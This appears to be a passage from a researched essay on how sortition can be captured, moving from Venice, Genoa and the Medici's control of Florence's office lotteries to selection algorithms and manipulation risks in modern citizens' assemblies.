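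A plotter who bribed the first nine electors could fill the group of 40 with allies, but the next draw would remove 28 of them at random. The remaining 12 would have to agree on 25 new names before another draw. The process was weakest near its end, because nine allies among the 11 electors left after the last draw could choose all 41 men who elected the Doge.

The draws also helped minorities. In Molinari's model, which assumes two disciplined factions, a faction with 40 per cent of a large assembly would lose every direct majority vote. If a draw picked nine electors, the faction would win about 27 times in 100 when they decided by simple majority, and about 36 times in 100 when seven of them had to agree. The second figure assumes that a deadlocked group chooses each side's candidate with a probability equal to that side's share of the nine. The model also implies that each turncoat is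 worth less to a briber before a draw, because a few turncoats can change the result of a direct vote but only slightly shift the odds when electors are drawn by lot.

Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, analysed the procedure as computer scientists. They found that it gave minorities some opportunities, favoured more popular candidates and offered "some resistance to corruption of voters". According to Molinari's summary of their simulations, repeating the rounds improved the minority's chances. But in a passage that Pack quotes in *Single Transferable Vote or Venetian Vote?*, they suspect that much of the procedure's complexity was "security theatre", meaning public precautions that reassure people without making anything safer. The long ritual let the nobles show one another that they took the choice seriously and would accept the winner, which may have helped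 to keep the peace but wouldn't have stopped a determined briber.

### Genoa's 28 bags

A fair draw can give almost all the power to one side, as it did in Genoa. In 1528, after decades of feuding between older and newer noble families, reformers merged them into a single ruling class and sorted them into 28 clans. Every year officials drew 14 or 15 names from each clan's bag to form a Great Council of 400, which elected the main officials by simple majority.

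In *Much ado about nothing*, Molinari (2023) simulated these rules using the surviving lists of nobles. The list from April 1528 contained 1,080 new nobles and 952 old ones, a split of 53 to 47 per cent. If each faction voted as a bloc, the new nobles had at least a 95 per cent chance of controlling the Great Council and about a 91 per cent chance of filling all eight seats on the board of governors. The old nobles had a real say only in decisions that needed a two-thirds majority.

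The size of the draw explains most of this result. When officials draw 400 names from about 2,000, the council closely matches the list, and even a slim majority on the list nearly always becomes a majority of seats. A draw of nine from the same list would give the new nobles a majority only about 58% of the time. The clans made the imbalance slightly worse, because large old families such as the Spinola got no more seats than small clans. A bigger panel is harder to bribe but easier to predict, so whoever controls the list gains more. Venice avoided part of this problem by using small groups and replacing them quickly.

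Molinari attributes the imbalance to poor design rather than a plot, so it probably doesn't count as capture. The simulation also describes only what the rules allowed. In practice, the two factions agreed informally within a few years to share the offices, and breaches of the agreement caused unrest. The republic reduced the role of the lot in 1547 and abolished the system of 28 clans in 1576.

Venice and Genoa both limited their lotteries to a closed class. Venice drew only from its noble Great Council, which grew from 480 men to more than 2,000. Genoa drew from a hereditary register of male nobles. Its law allowed men from ten new families to join each year, but on average only about four did between 1528 and 1575. The lotteries therefore shared out power within a ruling class whose membership depended mainly on birth, not on a vote like Florence's scrutiny.

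## Office and tax records of Florence: how the Medici controlled a lottery

Florence chose government officials by drawing names from bags, after a vote called the scrutiny decided whose names went in. A faction that controlled the scrutiny could control the government without tampering with the draw. The banker Cosimo de' Medici and his allies gained that control in 1434, and his family dominated Florence for the next 60 years while the draws continued.

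The evidence is unusually good because clerks recorded the names drawn from the bags and tax officials recorded what each household owned. Economists have linked the two sets of records to find out whom the lottery favoured and whether those men grew richer.

### Three steps to office

The lottery filled the city's three highest bodies. The most powerful was the Signoria, whose nine members (eight priors and the Standard-bearer of Justice) proposed new laws and served for two months. It consulted two colleges, the Twelve Good Men, who served for three months, and the sixteen district standard-bearers, who served for four. Because the terms were so short, the three bodies needed 150 office holders a year.

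Belloc, Drago and colleagues (2022), in *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture*, describe how the city found them:

1. Neighbourhoods and guilds nominated candidates, and a commission voted on each name. A man who won a majority became eligible for office.
2. Officials called accoppiatori put the approved names into bags, which they sorted by office, neighbourhood and major or minor guild. One man's name could go into several bags.
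3. A notary drew slips from the bags while the serving officials watched. He rejected anyone who was dead, away from the city, behind on his taxes or too young (the minimum age was 40 for the Standard-bearer and 30 for everyone else). He also rejected men who had held a top office too recently, or whose relatives had. He kept drawing until he had filled every seat.

The 117 members of the scrutiny commission were the 37 men then serving in the three bodies and 80 prominent citizens they had selected. The men in office therefore chose more than two-thirds of the people who decided who could succeed them, and cast the remaining votes themselves. They also had some control over when scrutinies took place. Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview*, a guide to the surviving office records, puts the ideal interval at about five years but notes that a group in power could gain by delaying a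 scrutiny.

The later steps were harder to abuse. Friars kept the bags locked in the sacristy of Santa Croce until the day of the draw. A new scrutiny didn't cancel the old bags, and the notary drew from the oldest ones first, so a faction that won one scrutiny still had to accept names its rivals had approved years before.

Many of the men whose names were drawn could not serve. Brown University's *RDRAW Codes for the Tre Maggiori and Guild Elections*, a tally of the outcomes, lists 33,150 draws that put a man in office in one of the three bodies, and almost as many that failed because the man was under age (19,109) or dead (13,813). Fathers often entered sons who were years too young to serve. *Online Tratte of Office Holders 1282-1532* (Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues, 2000) reproduces a slip from a draw in 1431 with the name of Zanobi Strozzi, who was 19. His name was drawn for the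 top offices only once, in 1472.

Florentines disagreed about whether the lottery worked. Tanzini (2019), in *Langages et pratiques du tirage au sort dans la vie publique*, contrasts two writers' views of the 1328 reform that introduced it. The merchant Giovanni Villani thought it fair and good for civic peace, while the humanist Leonardo Bruni, writing in the next century, complained that most of the men it selected were unfit for office. The names came from a list that somebody had already approved, so neither writer was describing a pure lottery. Tanzini finds that medieval Italian cities seldom left much to chance. In most thirteenth-century cities, the lottery only picked electors, who then named the officials, and often only members of the city council could take part.

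### Controls the Medici inherited

Earlier regimes had also favoured their friends. Accoppiatori preselected candidates for some draws in the 1340s. From about 1387, half of the priors from the major guilds came from a small separate bag, the borsellino, which held the names of men the ruling group trusted. According to Brown University, the notary went through fewer slips from this bag to fill a seat, which suggests that somebody had already removed the men who would fail the checks.

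In the Ciompi revolt of 1378, workers in trades without a guild tried to change the list by force. They won their own set of bags for the draw, but only one Signoria took office under the new rules.

Ruling groups may also have skipped the draw in a crisis. The register has no names for the Signoria chosen in October 1403, in October 1433, just after Cosimo's exile, or in October 1434, just after his return. Brown University suggests that the government may have filled these seats by appointment. If so, Cosimo's enemies and then his friends bypassed the lottery within a year of each other. Rival groups had also long used emergency commissions to bring one another down, according to *Crise, pouvoirs d'exception et assise d'une domination* (2023).

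The Medici therefore used mostly old methods, but much more regularly. Fubini and Saint-Upéry (2014) argue in *Le régime de Côme de Médicis au moment de son arrivée* that the new regime made no constitutional change at first, but turned extraordinary measures into normal practice.

### How Cosimo's allies took over the lists

In the 1420s Florence went to war with Milan and then tried to conquer Lucca, and it could no longer pay its mercenaries from ordinary taxes. In 1427 the city ordered a survey of every household's wealth so that it could tax them by ability to pay. It also borrowed from its richest citizens. Cosimo lent about 156,000 florins between 1430 and 1432, more than four times as much as any of his opponents. Families that now paid more tax wanted seats in the government, and Cosimo built a following among them.

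In September 1433 a Signoria that included allies of the rival Albizzi family exiled Cosimo. *The Medici's Quiet Coup* (Belloc, Galbiati and Drago, 2024) traces the decision to an allegation that Cosimo had tried to manipulate the selection of officials. A year later the draw produced a Signoria that included Medici supporters. It summoned the citizens to an assembly, which approved a balìa, a temporary commission with special powers. The balìa recalled Cosimo on 29 September 1434 and then exiled Rinaldo degli Albizzi, the leader of the other side. Cosimo's exile and return had both depended on which nine men were drawn for the Signoria, so he had good reason to control later draws.

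A new scrutiny and new bags soon followed. Belloc and colleagues summarise the changes from *The Government of Florence under the Medici* (1966), by the historian Nicolai Rubinstein:

| Step | Before 1434 | For the Signoria under the Medici |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny vote | The three top bodies and 80 citizens representing guilds and neighbourhoods | A balìa named by the three top bodies |
| Filling the bags | Accoppiatori carried out the commission's decisions exactly | Accoppiatori had wide discretion over the names |
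| Keeping the bags | Friars of Santa Croce | The accoppiatori, who brought them to the draw |
| Drawing the names | A notary | A notary and the accoppiatori |

The accoppiatori, who had been little more than clerks, could now hand-pick the men from whom the Signoria would be drawn. They also kept the bags between draws. The balìa ran the scrutiny for the two colleges too, but there the accoppiatori still had to follow its decisions and the friars still kept the bags. The Medici seem to have cared most about the Signoria, which could propose laws and, as 1434 had shown, start the process of creating a new balìa.

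The change is visible in the draw records. In the first decades of the century, the notary drew the names of more and more dead men because officials kept merging old bags with new ones. Under the Medici, the number of dead men drawn fell sharply, as it would if the regime had replaced the old bags entirely. That also removed the names approved by earlier commissions, which had helped protect against a single biased scrutiny.

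The number of under-age men rose at the same time. Rubinstein argues that the regime added the names of people who couldn't yet serve to the bags, to signal that they might belong to the elite one day. This favour pleased their families without taking a seat from anyone.

### What a filter does to a fair draw

In an invented example, neighbourhoods and guilds nominate 2,000 men, half of whom support the ruling faction and half oppose it. The commission approves 60 per cent of the supporters and 15 per cent of the opponents. The bag then holds the names of 600 supporters and 150 opponents, so the scrutiny alone has cut the opponents' share from 50 to 20 per cent.

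A notary now draws nine names fairly. Opponents need at least five of the nine for a majority. If each name has a 20 per cent chance of belonging to an opponent, the chance of exactly five opponents is 126 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.7 per cent, where 126 is the number of ways to choose five seats out of nine. Including the chances of six or more opponents brings the total to about 2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without the filter.

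Opponents would still get at least one seat in about 87 of 100 draws, and would hold nearly two of the nine seats on average, so the result wouldn't look like a purge. Someone could detect the bias from the approval rates, but only if they had the names of the men the commission turned down and knew which side those men were on.

A 2 per cent risk per draw would still have worried the Medici, because Florence chose a new Signoria six times a year. Over the 30 draws in the five years between scrutinies, opponents would have had about a 45 per cent chance of winning a majority at least once. A single hostile Signoria had exiled Cosimo in 1433.

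Hand-picking the names solves this problem. If the accoppiatori leave out enough approved opponents to cut the opponents' share of the bag from 20 to 10 per cent, the chance of an opposing majority falls to about 1 in 1,100 at each draw and to less than 3 per cent over five years. This may be why the Medici wanted control of the bags as well as the scrutiny. The example is simpler than the real system, in which separate bags guaranteed seats to each neighbourhood and to both groups of guilds, but none to opponents.

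### Who came out of the bags

Belloc and colleagues tested whether the real draws changed in this way. They analysed 34,546 draws for the three top bodies between 1393 and 1479, which involved 5,857 men from 748 families and put men in office 10,375 times. For the most important families, they also had a list of political loyalties in 1426, which the social scientists John Padgett and Christopher Ansell had compiled from evidence such as marriages, business partnerships and private letters. The list predates Cosimo's victory, so it doesn't count people who joined the winning side later, but it also can't show when a family changed sides.

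For each family, they tested whether men with that surname were drawn from the bags unusually often or rarely. In a fair lottery a surname shouldn't matter much, though across hundreds of tests about one family in 20 will stand out by chance.

Between 1393 and 1426, few families were drawn unusually often or unusually rarely, and those that were didn't follow factional lines. Among families of known loyalty, two opponents of the Medici and one ally were drawn unusually often, and another ally unusually rarely. After 1426, many more families stood out. In both 1427–56 and 1457–79, every family of known loyalty that was drawn unusually often was on the Medici side. In 1457–79, every family of known loyalty that was drawn unusually rarely had opposed the Medici. Some families could stand out by luck, but a split by faction is very unlikely to arise that way.

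The two factions' shares of all draws follow the same pattern. They were roughly equal until the end of the 1420s, and then the Medici faction's share rose while its opponents' share fell. The gap appears in the names drawn from the bags as well as in the men who took office, so the notary's checks on age and tax debts can't be the whole explanation. Somebody must have influenced the contents of the bags or the draw itself.

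Exile probably accounts for part of the gap, since the balìa banished some of the Albizzi's followers. The records don't distinguish the men the regime expelled from those it merely kept out of the bags. The Medici faction did both deliberately, but only keeping men out of the bags is a way of controlling a lottery.

### Why counting families would have missed it

Someone who measured diversity by counting families would have thought the lottery was becoming more open. The number of families holding at least one seat rose from 387 in 1393–1426 to 437 in 1427–56 and about 445 in 1457–79. Over the same periods, the share of seats held by the Ridolfi, the most successful family of the first period, fell from 1.57 per cent to 1.22 per cent and then 1.06 per cent. Belloc and colleagues conclude that power became, if anything, slightly less concentrated.

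In 1427–56, about 20 per cent of seats went to 145 families that had held none in the earlier period. These families were richer on average than those already in office, which fits the account of new taxpayers wanting a say. Belloc and colleagues see their admission as part of the Medici strategy, because it rewarded supporters and kept taxpayers content. But the period starts seven years before Cosimo took power, so some of the new families may have entered under the old regime.

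These figures also suggest that the regime was only partly new. Families that had held office before 1427 kept about 80 per cent of the seats. This is compatible with Fubini and Saint-Upéry's view that the Medici still relied on the privileged citizens who had formed the basis of power since the 1380s.

The invented example shows how a lottery can include many families and still be captured. Suppose the 2,000 nominees come from 400 families of five men each, half of them allied and half opposed, and the commission judges each man separately. Nearly all the allied families would have at least one name in the bag, as would about 56 per cent of the opposing families. More than three-quarters of the city's families would be eligible for office, but opponents would have almost no chance of a majority.

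Checking the legal quotas wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the Medici could fill every seat reserved for a neighbourhood or a minor guild with a supporter who belonged to it. The capture is visible only when someone sorts the names by faction. No Florentine office kept a register of factions, and the list used to sort them is a modern reconstruction.

### Whether office made men richer

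Belloc and colleagues matched office holders with the wealth surveys of 1427, 1457 and 1480 to find out whether they profited. They measured wealth by the value of a household's property, excluding the family home, and ranked each man from 0 to 100. A man with a rank of 70 owned more than about 70 per cent of households. The table gives the difference in rank for each extra term in office, first as a simple association and then as an estimate based on how often a man's name was drawn.

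| Terms served | Wealth survey | Men matched | Ranks per extra term | Estimate based on draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1393–1426 | 1427 | 484 | 1.06 | 0.07 |
| 1427–56 | 1457 | 861 | 2.84 | 1.58 |
| 1457–79 | 1480 | 1,083 | 4.54 | 2.97 |

The simple association grew more than fourfold, although only the difference between the first and last periods is statistically clear. The association alone doesn't prove that office made anyone rich. Able or well-connected men may have both held more offices and made more money, and a man who was behind on his taxes couldn't serve.

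The early lottery offers a way round this difficulty. Historians, including Brucker and Najemy, think the draws were honest until at least the late 1420s. So in that period, among men from the same neighbourhood and the same type of bag, how often a man's name was drawn was largely luck. If holding office made men rich, the lucky ones should have ended up richer. Each extra draw went with 0.27 extra terms in office but only 0.018 extra ranks of wealth. That is about 0.07 ranks per term, which is practically nothing.

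The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 484 men. Its margin of error runs from a loss of about 2.4 ranks per term to a gain of about 2.5, so men may still have profited modestly from office before the Medici. The early draws also weren't perfectly even, since a man whose name was in several bags had more chances and the borsellino already favoured men the government trusted. The comparison accounts for the type of bag but not for how many bags held a man's name.

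The method no longer works after 1434, because the regime chose the names. A man whose name was drawn often may have been a Medici favourite, and favourites could have grown rich through the family's bank or its friends without holding office. The estimates of 1.58 and 2.97 in the table therefore reflect both luck in the draw and Medici favour. Belloc and colleagues interpret only the estimate for the early period as causal.

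For the later periods, Belloc and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. If office holders were simply men who were already rich, the association between office and wealth should disappear after accounting for their earlier wealth. It didn't, but the test covers only the 200 men who also appear in the 1427 survey and the 280 who appear in both the 1457 and 1480 surveys. In the first group, the association rose slightly, from 1.97 to 2.23 ranks per term. In the second, it fell by a third, from 3.50 to 2.34, so earlier wealth probably explains part of the later association, though Belloc and colleagues treat the change as small. The average time in office mostly fell, so office holders didn't have longer to enrich themselves.

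The city's loans are the most direct evidence of how men might have profited. Usury law limited the interest that Florence could openly pay, so officials recorded loans in a foreign currency and claimed at repayment that the currency had risen in value. The rates they agreed ranged from 5 to 50 per cent a year, so officials could favour some lenders over others.

Belloc and colleagues collected the terms of 159 loans to the city. Before 1434, Medici allies and other lenders received about the same interest rate. In 1440–41, the allies received about five percentage points more. Families that had served more often in office also received higher rates in those years, but not before 1434. However, the loans came from only 28 lenders, and the evidence from after the takeover covers just two years. The allies were also lending much larger sums by then, about 2,900 florins on average compared with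 700 for everyone else. A city short of money might have paid higher rates for large loans regardless of who made them.

Their estimate of the total cost is rougher still. They assume that a third of the association between office and wealth came from diverting public money, and multiply the gain by the number of offices. The result is between 5.8 and 22.6 per cent of what the city raised each year in forced loans, its main direct tax, but the paper's introduction gives 2.75 to 10.6 per cent of direct taxes. The study doesn't seem to have been published in a journal. EconPapers' *Details about Marianna Belloc*, which Belloc last updated in February 2024, lists it only as a discussion paper, and the 2024 column still cites the 2022 version.

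Florence meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement of deliberate action better than most cases, because the rule changes of 1434 were deliberate and the draws began to favour one faction at about the same time. Harm to the public is less certain, because the evidence for it is mainly the wealth estimates and a small set of loans.

### The end of the lottery

The Medici had left the constitution formally intact, so they had little legal protection when they lost support. Cosimo's great-grandson Piero had no official power. When he gave in to an invading French king in 1494, the members of the three top bodies turned against him and forced him into exile.

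The new regime created a Great Council of more than 3,000 citizens, which suspended the lottery in 1495 and chose officials through electors instead. A man could sit on the council if his name or a close relative's had ever come up in a draw for the three top bodies. Through the names they had put in the bags, the Medici therefore helped determine who could take part in the republic that replaced them.

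## Recruitment data and selection algorithms: who ends up in a modern assembly

Most of the filtering in modern assemblies happens between the two lotteries, when people invited at random decide whether to join the pool from which a computer draws the panel. There is no commission like the one in Florence that voted on whose names went into the bags. Average acceptance rates are typically between 2 and 5 per cent, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), so an organiser who sends 10,000 invitations can expect 200 to 500 volunteers.

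### Who accepts

Graduates accept invitations more readily than other people, so they are usually overrepresented among volunteers. A quota can correct the number of graduates on the panel, but not the differences between people in a group who volunteer and those who don't. Suppose a proposal splits every education group evenly, and 4 per cent of its supporters accept the invitation but only 2 per cent of its opponents do, both of which are within the normal range. Two-thirds of the volunteers will be supporters, and so will about two-thirds of the panel, even if it meets its education quotas exactly.

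Interest in politics probably has a similar effect, since people who find politics tedious have little reason to give up several weekends to it. It is also harder to correct for than education, because a quota needs a figure for the whole population and a census doesn't record political interest.

Formal exclusions matter less than refusals because they remove few people. They include the bar on elected politicians and, in some selection software, an option to keep two members of one household off the same panel. Refusals remove at least 95 of every 100 people invited. Assemblies usually pay their members and cover their travel (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025, *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*). Pay removes one reason to refuse, but it doesn't help someone who can't get the time off work.

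### Quotas on opinions

According to Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*, the organisers of Climate Assembly UK reserved 88 of its 110 seats for residents of towns and cities and 22 for people in the countryside, because about 80 per cent of the population is urban.

Quotas involve judgement even when the population figures are clear. The Center for Climate Assemblies gave exact targets for one panel of 75 people and ranked the targets by importance. No possible panel could meet them all, so the ranking determined which groups fell below their targets.

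Quotas on opinions need even more judgement. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a population in which 80 per cent of people are more concerned about climate change and 20 per cent are less concerned. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and only 4 are less concerned, so the more concerned people were six times as likely to volunteer. A plain draw of ten panel members would leave out the less concerned group entirely about 65 per cent of the time. An attitude quota fixes this by reserving two of the ten seats for that group.

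The proportions in this example come from a real pool of 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, which the 2021 paper lists without a name. Climate Assembly UK, whose organisers set quotas on concern about climate change, had the same numbers of volunteers and seats.

There is a strong case for such quotas when self-selection is this severe, because without them opponents could fairly dismiss the panel as a meeting of people who already agreed. But somebody has to choose which opinion to balance. Suppose a government wants an assembly to endorse a fuel tax that 40 per cent of the population and 60 per cent of the volunteers support. If it balances the panel by climate concern, it can truthfully say that it included people who worry less about the climate, but supporters of the tax may still hold most of the seats.

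Seat quotas also depend on how the question is worded and how its answers are grouped. Organisers who count "fairly concerned" people as concerned will reserve fewer seats for everyone else than organisers who count only the "very concerned". Party affiliation has a more obvious benchmark, but it may be a poor guide to people's views on a local planning dispute.

The commissioner's own people help set the selection criteria, so a commissioner could steer an assembly by choosing which attitude the quota covers. An attitude quota still seems better than none when one side is six times as likely to volunteer, as long as someone other than the commissioner chooses the attitude.

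### How the software draws a panel

Quotas make an equal lottery impossible. In the climate example, four less concerned volunteers share two seats, so each has a 50 per cent chance, while the 96 others share eight seats and have about 8 per cent each. With six or seven overlapping quotas, the software can divide the chances in many ways, so each volunteer's chance depends partly on the choice of algorithm.

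The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels, used to rely on an algorithm called Legacy. It picked people one at a time and avoided anyone whose selection seemed likely to break a quota later. The 2021 paper compared Legacy with a new algorithm, Leximin, on ten real pools, five of which are in the table.

| Organisation | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance under Legacy | Lowest chance under Leximin |
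|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% or less | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% or less | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% or less | 5.1% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% or less | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% or less | 20.0% |

The Legacy algorithm was least likely to select volunteers with several characteristics that were overrepresented in the pool. In a typical pool, the person with the lowest chance of selection was at least 100 times less likely to be chosen than the average volunteer. Such people couldn't make up for this by accepting more invitations, because the average acceptance rate is at least 2 per cent, so even someone who always accepted would volunteer at most 50 times as often as average. Legacy therefore acted as an eligibility filter, though apparently by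 accident. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used Leximin for more than 40 panels.

Leximin and its rivals all meet the same quotas but pursue different goals:

- **Leximin** makes the lowest chance in the pool as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.
- **Nash** maximises the product of everyone's chances. Two people with chances of 5 per cent each have a higher product than two with 1 and 9 per cent, so it also tends to even chances out.
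- **Minimax** makes the highest chance as low as possible.
- **Goldilocks** limits both extremes. It divides the highest chance by the average, divides the average by the lowest chance, and makes the sum of the two results as small as possible.
- **Maxentropy** ignores individual chances and makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely.

Suppose that under Goldilocks the average chance is 4 per cent, the highest 20 per cent and the lowest 1 per cent. The score is 20/4 plus 4/1, or 9. Doubling the lowest chance to 2 per cent would cut the score by 2, so the change is worthwhile unless it pushes the highest chance above 28 per cent.

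Maxentropy is the easiest algorithm to explain. It gives the same result as drawing 40 names at random and redrawing all 40 until a set meets the quotas. Repeated drawing would take far too long in practice, so the algorithm uses a faster method.

In *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), de Azevedo and Gölz, who designed maxentropy, also point out that the other algorithms fix each person's chance of selection but not which people can serve together. For example, a coin toss between two prearranged panels of 40 gives everyone in a pool of 80 an equal chance, but a briber who had seen the two lists would know the full membership of each possible panel before the toss. Leximin's usual software chooses from a fairly small set of panels, though many more than two. Once the organiser and the programmer have set the quotas, maxentropy leaves them no choice over which panels can be drawn.

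### Lying to get a seat

Volunteers report their own characteristics, and organisers can't check most opinions. A lie can greatly raise a volunteer's chance of selection. Suppose organisers fill 40 seats from a pool of 1,000 people and reserve 10 of them for a group with 20 members in the pool. The other 980 people compete for 30 seats, so each has a 3.1 per cent chance. If one of them falsely claims to belong to the group, 21 people compete for the 10 reserved seats, and the liar's chance rises to 47.6 per cent.

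The 2023 paper defines three measures of manipulation, each of which assumes the most damaging lies that a given number of people could tell:

- internal manipulation, the most that liars can raise the chance of one of their own number;
- external manipulation, the most that they can lower an honest person's chance;
- composition manipulation, the most seats that they can win for a group, on average, at the expense of others.

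In the example, the single liar gains 44.6 percentage points and costs each genuine member 2.4 points. The liar also takes about half a reserved seat on average. A coalition of 20 liars does more damage to the group, although each liar gains less:

| Number of liars | Each liar's chance | Each genuine member's chance | Reserved seats the liars take, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | 0 |
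| 1 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 25% | 25% | 5 |

The quotas would still appear full in every case. A publicly verifiable draw wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the false answers are given before the draw.

A larger pool makes lying less effective. If the organisers recruited 2,000 people in the same proportions, a lie would raise the outsider's chance from 1.5 to 24.4 per cent. Changing the algorithm would make no difference, because Leximin, Nash, Goldilocks and Maxentropy all give the same chances when there is only one quota category with exact targets.

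### When quotas overlap

The algorithms differ when a panel has to satisfy several quotas at once. The following case adapts an argument from the 2023 paper. A panel of 40 needs 20 rural and 20 urban members, and also 20 members who are concerned about the climate and 20 who aren't. The pool of 1,000 contains:

- 800 concerned urban people;
- 100 concerned rural people;
- 100 unconcerned urban people;
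- no unconcerned rural people.

Every panel that meets both quotas has 20 concerned rural members and 20 unconcerned urban members, so the 800 concerned urban volunteers have no chance of being selected.

Now one concerned rural volunteer, who would have a 20 per cent chance of selection if honest, claims to be unconcerned. Any panel that includes this person has room for one concerned urban member. Leximin raises the lowest chances first, and the 800 concerned urban volunteers have the lowest. They can get a seat only when the liar does, so Leximin puts the liar on every panel. Nash does the same. The table shows the liar's chance in larger pools with the same proportions and only one liar.

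| Volunteers | Chance if honest | Leximin or Nash | Goldilocks | Maxentropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 100% | 36% | 77% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 100% | 11% | 24% |

Goldilocks and Maxentropy do much better than Leximin, but only in pools far larger than any organiser is likely to recruit. The case is deliberately extreme, since real quotas usually allow a range. In the nine real pools studied in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024), every volunteer could fit on at least one valid panel.

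### What the mathematics proves

Flanigan and colleagues proved in 2023 that under the Leximin and Nash algorithms, one person can go from no chance of selection to a certain seat by lying, however large the pool. They also proved that no algorithm can correct for self-selection without leaving some incentive to lie, because the correction gives people from scarce groups better chances and so gives others a reason to pretend to belong to those groups. At best, the possible gain from lying is inversely proportional to the size of the pool.

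The paper suggests reducing manipulation by dropping quotas on characteristics with severe self-selection. Concern about climate change is one such characteristic, so following this advice could mean dropping the attitude quota that a climate assembly needs most.

Baharav and Flanigan proved a guarantee for Goldilocks that covers coalitions. If *c* people lie in a pool of *n*, the most that any of them can gain grows in line with √*c*/*n*, provided the pool contains plenty of every type of person it includes. Under Leximin and Nash, the gain can grow in line with *c*/*n*. If 1 per cent of volunteers lie and the pool grows from 1,000 to 4,000, the limit for Goldilocks halves, while the possible gain under Leximin and Nash doesn't fall. These are rates of growth, so they can't be used alone to work out a liar's chance of selection in a particular pool.

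De Azevedo and Gölz proved that Maxentropy eventually reaches the best possible rate as the pool grows, again provided the pool has enough people of the right types. Their formula caps anyone's chance at *k*/(*κ*^*k* × *n*), where *k* is the number of seats, *n* is the size of the pool and *κ* is roughly the share of the pool held by the smallest group needed to build a valid panel. With 40 seats and a share of one-tenth, the cap stays above 100 per cent until the pool has more than 10⁴¹ people. The cap is very loose, and the true gain falls much sooner, as the table above shows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for an organiser with 500 volunteers.

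### Results from real pools

Tests on real pools are more useful to organisers than these limits. Baharav and Flanigan used nine pools to compare the lowest and highest chances of selection under each algorithm with the best that any algorithm could achieve. Goldilocks came within 10 per cent of the best on both measures in seven pools. Leximin did very well on the lowest chance, but in one pool its highest chance was 3.5 times the achievable minimum. Minimax gave at least one person no chance of selection in eight pools.

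They also simulated one volunteer who lied by giving the rarest answer to every question. In two of the three pools they highlight, the liar gained far less under Goldilocks than under Maximin, a simpler relative of Leximin. In the third, the quotas guaranteed someone a seat whichever algorithm they used. Goldilocks did better there only after they doubled the pool by copying every volunteer. Organizers of a real assembly would have to recruit the extra volunteers by post, which is much harder.

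De Azevedo and Gölz had a larger collection of 86 real pools, mainly from Britain, Canada and Australia. Maxentropy produced a panel for 78 of them. The eight failures all had at least eight quota categories, so an organiser who wants this algorithm may have to settle for fewer quotas. On the 47 pools that every algorithm could handle, they compared the chances it gave with those of its rivals:

| | Maxentropy | Legacy | Leximin | Goldilocks |
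|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance, median pool | 0.8% | 0.1% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Highest chance, average | 90.9% | 87.6% | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| Highest chance, median pool | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row matters most for capture. In at least half of these assemblies, one or more volunteers were practically certain of a seat before the draw, whichever algorithm the organisers used, so the lottery didn't protect against someone bribing or grooming them in advance. A faction would have to identify these volunteers by seeing the pool or guessing well. The organiser's staff have access to the pool, and a volunteer with a rare combination of characteristics may be easy to spot. Looser quotas or a larger pool would fix this, but a better algorithm mostly wouldn't.

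Maxentropy was more likely than leximin to meet targets for characteristics without a quota. De Azevedo and Gölz tested this by removing one quota at a time, such as the one for age, and checking how often the panel still met it. Leximin's usual software often had no chance of doing so, because it chose from a limited set of panels that all missed the target. This advantage of maxentropy should extend to characteristics that organisers never measure, although no algorithm can select people who didn't volunteer.

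Organisers can get this benefit without giving up fair individual chances, because a second version of the algorithm keeps the chances calculated by Leximin or Goldilocks and makes everything else as random as possible. It worked with Leximin's chances on 48 of the 86 pools. For now, Goldilocks seems safer where the main worry is lying, and Maxentropy where it is that somebody has arranged the possible panels.

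### What practitioners have seen

The proofs assume that liars know everybody's answers, understand the algorithm and coordinate perfectly. In practice, according to the organisers who spoke to Baharav and Flanigan, people sometimes falsely claim to belong to a marginalised group, usually one that is scarce in the pool and hard to check. They seem to want a seat for themselves or an extra seat for their side, and they mostly act alone. These anecdotes don't show how often people lie, and organisers would be more likely to notice a clumsy lie than a careful one.

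One person lying to get a seat isn't capture, because no powerful faction is involved. Baharav and Flanigan warn that organised lying could become more common if assemblies gain political importance. But only people who happen to receive an invitation can lie on a faction's behalf, which would make it harder for the faction to win seats this way.

A movement might not need to lie to win seats. Suppose 1 per cent of the population is loyal to it, and it tells these followers to accept any invitation they get. Of 10,000 invitations, about 100 will reach followers. If they all accept, and everyone else accepts at the usual rate of 2 to 5 per cent, followers will make up between 17 and 34 per cent of the pool. If their share is similar in every quota group, they can expect 7 to 13 of 40 seats, a range that includes the 11 needed to block a recommendation.

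Neither a demographic quota nor a better algorithm would prevent this, because every follower would have answered truthfully. A quota on the relevant attitude would prevent it if the organisers anticipated the campaign. So would a higher acceptance rate, since the same followers would make up only about 5 per cent of the pool if 20 per cent of everyone else accepted. Organisers with money to spend on integrity would probably protect it better by spending on door-to-door recruitment than on new software.

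### Drop-outs and alternates

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members drop out or don't turn up. Assos and colleagues collected records from 3 assemblies in the United States and 22 in Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out at higher rates. The likely reasons are ordinary, such as illness, a cancelled babysitter or a change of shift, and are harder to overcome on a low income.

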